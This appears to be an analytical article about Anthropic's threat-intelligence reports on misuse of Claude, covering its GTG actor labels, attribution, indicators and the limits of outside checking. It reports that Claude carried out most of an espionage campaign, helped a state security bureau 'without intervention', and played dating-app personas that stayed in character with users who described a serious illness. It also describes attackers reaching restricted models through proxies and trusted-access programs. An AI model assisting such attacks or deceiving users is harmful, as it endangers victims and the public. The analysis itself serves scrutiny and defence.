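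Security professionals whose work is affected by these blocks can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, and those who meet its criteria may get access to Claude with adjusted safeguards. Anthropic has a similar Life Sciences Verification Program because biologists' questions about viruses can also be blocked. Verification lets Anthropic consider the person or organization behind a prompt instead of relying on the prompt and the user's word.

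Users also need to know when a safeguard has affected them. In June 2026, after a backlash, Anthropic said it would tell users when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). This should help legitimate researchers work out when to apply for verification, though it also gives attackers some idea of what the safeguards catch.

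Verification also creates a security risk, because an account with fewer restrictions is more valuable to a thief. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that some groups were already trying to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted access programs.

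## What do the GTG numbers mean, and how far can outsiders check the findings?

Investigators usually see what someone is doing long before they know who it is. A label lets them collect the accounts, tools and targets in one file without guessing at a name. If they later work out who is responsible, they can add the name, and they can merge two files that turn out to describe the same people.

Each company sees different evidence, so each tends to keep its own labels. Microsoft gives an unfamiliar group a temporary "Storm" number and later a weather name whose second word shows a country or a motive. Blizzard means Russia, for example, and Tempest means financial crime. So one group can end up with several names. In August 2025, Anthropic listed three for the North Koreans behind the Contagious Interview campaign: Famous Chollima, DEV#POPPER and UNC5342.

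### How the labels work

GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, and Anthropic defines GTGs as its "internal designators for actors observed to be abusing AI". Anthropic uses the word "group" loosely. GTG-50029 was one hacktivist, GTG-34001 covers separate operations at three Iranian institutions, and GTG-50014 covers several suspected ShinyHunters affiliates with their own tools.

In 2025 the labels had four digits. Only two of the ten cases in Anthropic's August report had labels: GTG-2002, the data extortionist, and GTG-5004, the British ransomware seller. GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group, followed in November. Guru and colleagues still wrote GTG-1002 in June 2026. By September every label had five digits, and Anthropic's report that month mentions "GTG-10002, as previously reported", which is almost certainly the same group with an extra zero.

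Anthropic explained the letters in that report but not the numbers. The table lists the new labels beside Anthropic's descriptions of the actors. The biology cases have no labels.

| Label | Actor | Chapter |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-04001 | Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic | Influence |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking espionage group | Cyber |
| GTG-14010, 14020, 14021, 14022 | China-based operations against Uyghurs, religious groups and dissidents | Surveillance |
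| GTG-15001 | Chinese dating app studio | Fraud |
| GTG-16001, 16002, 16003, 16005, 16006, 16008, 16012 | Seven Chinese AI developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba | Distillation |
| GTG-17001, 17002, 17003 | China-based weapons developers and intelligence writer | Weapons |
| GTG-20006 | Russian espionage actor | Cyber |
| GTG-24015 | People producing content for Russian state media | Influence |
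| GTG-27005, 27006 | Russian drone developers and a procurement manager | Weapons |
| GTG-30004, 30005, 30006 | Iranian actors who profiled people, tracked US ships or wrote malware | Surveillance |
| GTG-34001 | Three Iranian propaganda operations | Influence |
| GTG-34007 | Two Iranian security units | Surveillance |
| GTG-50014, 50020, 50021, 50029 | Criminals and a hacktivist | Cyber |
| GTG-50027 | Consultant working for Mali's intelligence service | Surveillance |
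| GTG-54002, 54004, 54006 | French advertising agency and lone operators in Kenya and Bangladesh | Influence |
| GTG-54009 | Commercial surveillance vendor | Surveillance |
| GTG-84002, 84005, 84006 | Operation directed from the UAE, Istanbul technology company and Iranian opposition network | Influence |
| GTG-87001 | Weapons engineers in Yemen | Weapons |

The first digit of a GTG number seems to show where an actor comes from, or that the actor is private. All the labels starting with 1 belong to Chinese actors, those starting with 2 to Russians and those starting with 3 to Iranians. Labels starting with 5 belong to criminals, businesses and individuals from many places. The four labels starting with 8 all have some connection to the Middle East, but with so few, that could be a coincidence.

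There are exceptions, such as GTG-04001, which worked for a Russian state operation but has a number starting with 0. SiliconANGLE reported from Klein's April 2026 talk that the extortionist behind GTG-2002 was a Russian cybercriminal, yet the number for GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, starts with 5. Anthropic may have had better evidence of where the GTG-2002 extortionist lived, or it may have changed its numbering rule. A first digit of 1 or 2 also doesn't prove government involvement. Anthropic judged that the drone developers in GTG-27005 were freelancers, and GTG-15001 is a business.

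The second digit matches the type of misuse more closely: 0 for cyber operations, 4 for influence and surveillance, 5 for fraud, 6 for distillation and 7 for weapons. The four exceptions are all in the surveillance chapter. Three are Iranian actors whose work included malware or research into software weaknesses, so the team may have opened those cases as cyber operations. The fourth is the consultant in Mali.

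The last three digits look like a count that restarts for each pair of opening digits, since GTG-16001, GTG-17001 and GTG-87001 all exist. If so, missing numbers such as 16004 and 16007 may belong to actors that Anthropic has never described in public, or Anthropic may have merged some files or skipped some numbers. All of this is inference from 39 labels, which a different numbering system could also have produced.

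Other researchers have begun to use the labels. Malpedia, a catalog of malicious software hosted by the German research organization Fraunhofer, lists GTG-1002 and most of the newer labels. An entry there helps people find Anthropic's report but does not confirm its findings.

### GTG-20006 and Midnight Blizzard

GTG-20006 used Claude in an espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The actor was particularly interested in Ukrainian officials and military drone technology. One operator was a Russian speaker who used the name "JackPoterz".

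Anthropic wrote that its attribution was "consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard". Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a group that the US and British governments have identified as part of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

This wording means only that others have made the link and that Anthropic's own evidence does not contradict it. Anthropic did not claim to have established the link itself, and it did not say which public reporting it meant. It also gave no confidence level, although it did for several other cases in the same report. The same evidence could also fit another Russian agency, which might want Ukrainian officials' email and drone designs too.

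Anthropic cited a July 2026 Microsoft report on CaptiveCrunch, Microsoft's name for a way of attacking hotel guests through the Wi-Fi. GTG-20006 used this method. Anthropic cited the report for the method, not for the identity of the people behind it.

Readers can easily lose these distinctions. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) kept fairly close to Anthropic's wording, calling the campaign "Russian-aligned". But Maier (2026) wrote in a newsletter review, *AI in the Crosshairs*, that the team had compared its list of domains with Microsoft reports that already named Midnight Blizzard. Anthropic did not describe such a comparison.

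### Criticism of the November 2025 report

In November 2025, Anthropic said it believed GTG-1002's campaign was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly without human intervention. Outsiders had very little to test this claim with, because Anthropic published no IP addresses, domains, file samples or code, named no victims, and cited no outside confirmation.

Security researchers criticized the missing indicators most, because they could not search their own records for the group without them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with some organizations, but everyone else still had to trust the company.

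There were also doubts about the headline figure, Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic did not define a unit of work, which could be requests, hours or the importance of each task. The report has two worked examples that compare Claude's time with the operator's. In one, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database and the operator spent five to 20 minutes on review. Measured by time, Claude's share in the two examples would be anywhere from about 86 to 99 percent, so Anthropic probably used some other measure. The estimate is plausible as a rough description, but nobody outside Anthropic could reproduce it.

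Skeptics also objected to the description of the operation as "highly sophisticated". Anthropic's own account partly supports this objection, since it describes a group that relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools and put its effort into connecting them to Claude.

Another puzzle was why Chinese state hackers would use an American service where they could be monitored when they had Chinese models. The September 2026 report makes this seem less odd, because it describes many users with links to the Chinese state who went to some trouble to reach Claude through proxies. But the evidence for those cases also comes from Anthropic.

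### Indicators and outside confirmation

Anthropic published much more technical detail in September 2026. Five of the six labeled cyber cases (all but GTG-10007) have public indicators, as do the dating app case and most of the influence and surveillance cases. The weapons, biology and distillation cases have none.

The indicators vary in quality. A company can search its records for GTG-50029's IP addresses, but it can do much less with the lists for the Chinese surveillance cases, which include target categories and typical official vocabulary. For GTG-54009, Anthropic listed fake social media accounts that it didn't think anyone had used in a real operation, and hashtags that it warned were not signs of the actor.

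Even good indicators let outsiders check only part of a finding. If a company finds one of the ShinyHunters addresses in its logs, it has evidence that the attackers were there, but it cannot tell whether Claude helped them, because only Anthropic has the conversations. Maier noted that Anthropic had released no full logs or transcripts and that nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the report.

In November 2025, Anthropic said that it could see only how people used Claude, but that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models". Other AI companies would have to confirm that from their own data.

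For a few of the September cases, there is evidence from elsewhere:

- **GTG-04001:** This has the best support. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, gave Anthropic the original tip and independently confirmed who was involved. It had also reported that Wagner created and funded the radio station that the operation used.
- **GTG-54009:** In 2023, Forbidden Stories, a network of journalists, described a surveillance product sold by a company called S2T, based on a leaked brochure. The product closely resembles what Anthropic saw someone building. This supports the link to S2T, but Anthropic could not confirm the later stages that the journalists described.
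- **GTG-24015:** Anthropic matched text that Claude had written to posts by Sputnik outlets. Anyone can look up the posts, but only Anthropic can show that the text came from Claude.
- **Distillation:** In the same week as the report, three US agencies, among them the FBI and the National Security Agency, issued an advisory accusing Chinese developers of systematically distilling American models. CyberScoop did not report whether the agencies had their own evidence or relied on what the AI companies had told them.

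The agencies' accusation supports the general claim about distillation but not Anthropic's figures. For example, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, and outsiders cannot repeat that count.

### How many banned actors?

The SANS Institute abstract for Klein's April 2026 talk gives a total of nearly 600, but Klein said 800 in the talk, and the two figures are hard to reconcile. According to SiliconANGLE, Klein said a report on the 800 should be available soon. The June study of 832 accounts is evidently that report.

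Klein probably got the figure of 800 by rounding a count from the dataset that Guru and colleagues used. They gave Verizon 11 months of that data for its annual report on breaches, in which Verizon counted 793 actors, and then added a twelfth month for their own study.

The 600 figure doesn't fit the others, because it covers twelve months but is almost 200 lower than the 11-month figure. The most likely explanation is that Klein submitted the abstract before the team had finished mapping accounts. The abstract doesn't explain how he counted, so he may also have used a narrower definition.

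None of these figures shows how common cyber misuse is. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) calls the 832 accounts "just a subset" of those banned in that period. Accounts needed enough detail to be included, so heavy users of Claude are probably overrepresented. The September cases are even less representative, because Anthropic picked them as notable rather than typical. They show what kinds of misuse are possible, but not what is usual or whether misuse is becoming more frequent.

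### Uplift without a comparison group

The team can't measure uplift because it can't see how much harm someone would have done without AI. Researchers would normally look for a comparison group, such as similar attackers who had no AI, but Anthropic's data cover only people who used Claude and got caught. Its statements about uplift are therefore expert judgments rather than measurements.

In the June study, Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They took this as a sign that AI was helping attackers do more sophisticated work, but acknowledged that better detection may have contributed. Claude also changed during that year. Without a comparison group, no one can tell how much each factor contributed.

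The way the researchers built the score makes it harder to interpret. They found that the 54 actors who used AI for lateral movement (moving from one system to another inside a network) had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. But they also wrote that lateral movement is among the activities with the most weight in their scoring, so the weighting probably accounts for some of that difference. They checked for this kind of circularity by removing another component, technical skill, and the ranking of the 832 accounts hardly changed (a correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order). They reported no similar check for lateral movement.

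Klein gave a different figure in a talk in April. According to an account on the SANS Institute website, he said 48% of tracked actors had gained "meaningful capability uplift" from AI between July 2025 and February 2026. The account does not explain what counted as meaningful.

Some of the data suggest that AI has changed the speed and scale of attacks more than their nature. TechTarget reported that less than 2.5% of AI-assisted actions in the data Anthropic analyzed with Verizon involved uncommon techniques. Anthropic also found that the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The small difference could mean that AI has nearly closed the gap between them, or that the number of techniques was never a good measure of skill. Telling which is right would take similar figures from before attackers had AI.

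Comparing one actor's attacks before and after it adopted AI would give some evidence of how much AI helped. GTG-50020 used to break into hotel booking and financial technology platforms, and later used AI agents to help attack about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The scale looks much larger, but Anthropic did not say how much AI the actor had used in the earlier break-ins.

### Anthropic's interest in publishing

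Anthropic sells the product that these reports are about, and some of its findings are convenient for it. Maier thought the September report was also a defense of that product, because it stressed that the misuse had not involved the newer, better-protected Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic noted one exception, a distillation case. In November 2025, the company also argued that it should keep developing Claude because defenders need the same abilities that attackers had exploited.

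The conflict of interest is greatest in the distillation chapter, where Anthropic accuses seven other AI developers, several of them direct competitors, of taking its work. The accusations may well be true, but this chapter has no public indicators, and independent checking would be most valuable here.

But Anthropic also published a lot that a company seeking only good publicity would have left out. It disclosed that Claude had helped a Chinese state security bureau across many sessions "without intervention", and that the dating app's personas stayed in character even when users told them about a serious illness. It also reported that its biology safeguards, which it said were designed for other risks, did little to hinder two toxin projects. These admissions are easier to believe than the flattering findings because Anthropic gains little from them.

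Disclosure is also useful because other companies can block the published domains and addresses whether or not they accept Anthropic's account of who was behind them. As far as Anthropic knew, no private company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons. Klein told the SANS audience that he hoped other AI labs would be equally open.

The basic problem is that Anthropic chooses the cases and keeps the evidence, and more reports of this kind would not solve it. Independent reviewers could help by examining a sample of the team's files under a confidentiality agreement, as long as the sample included cases Anthropic had decided not to publish.
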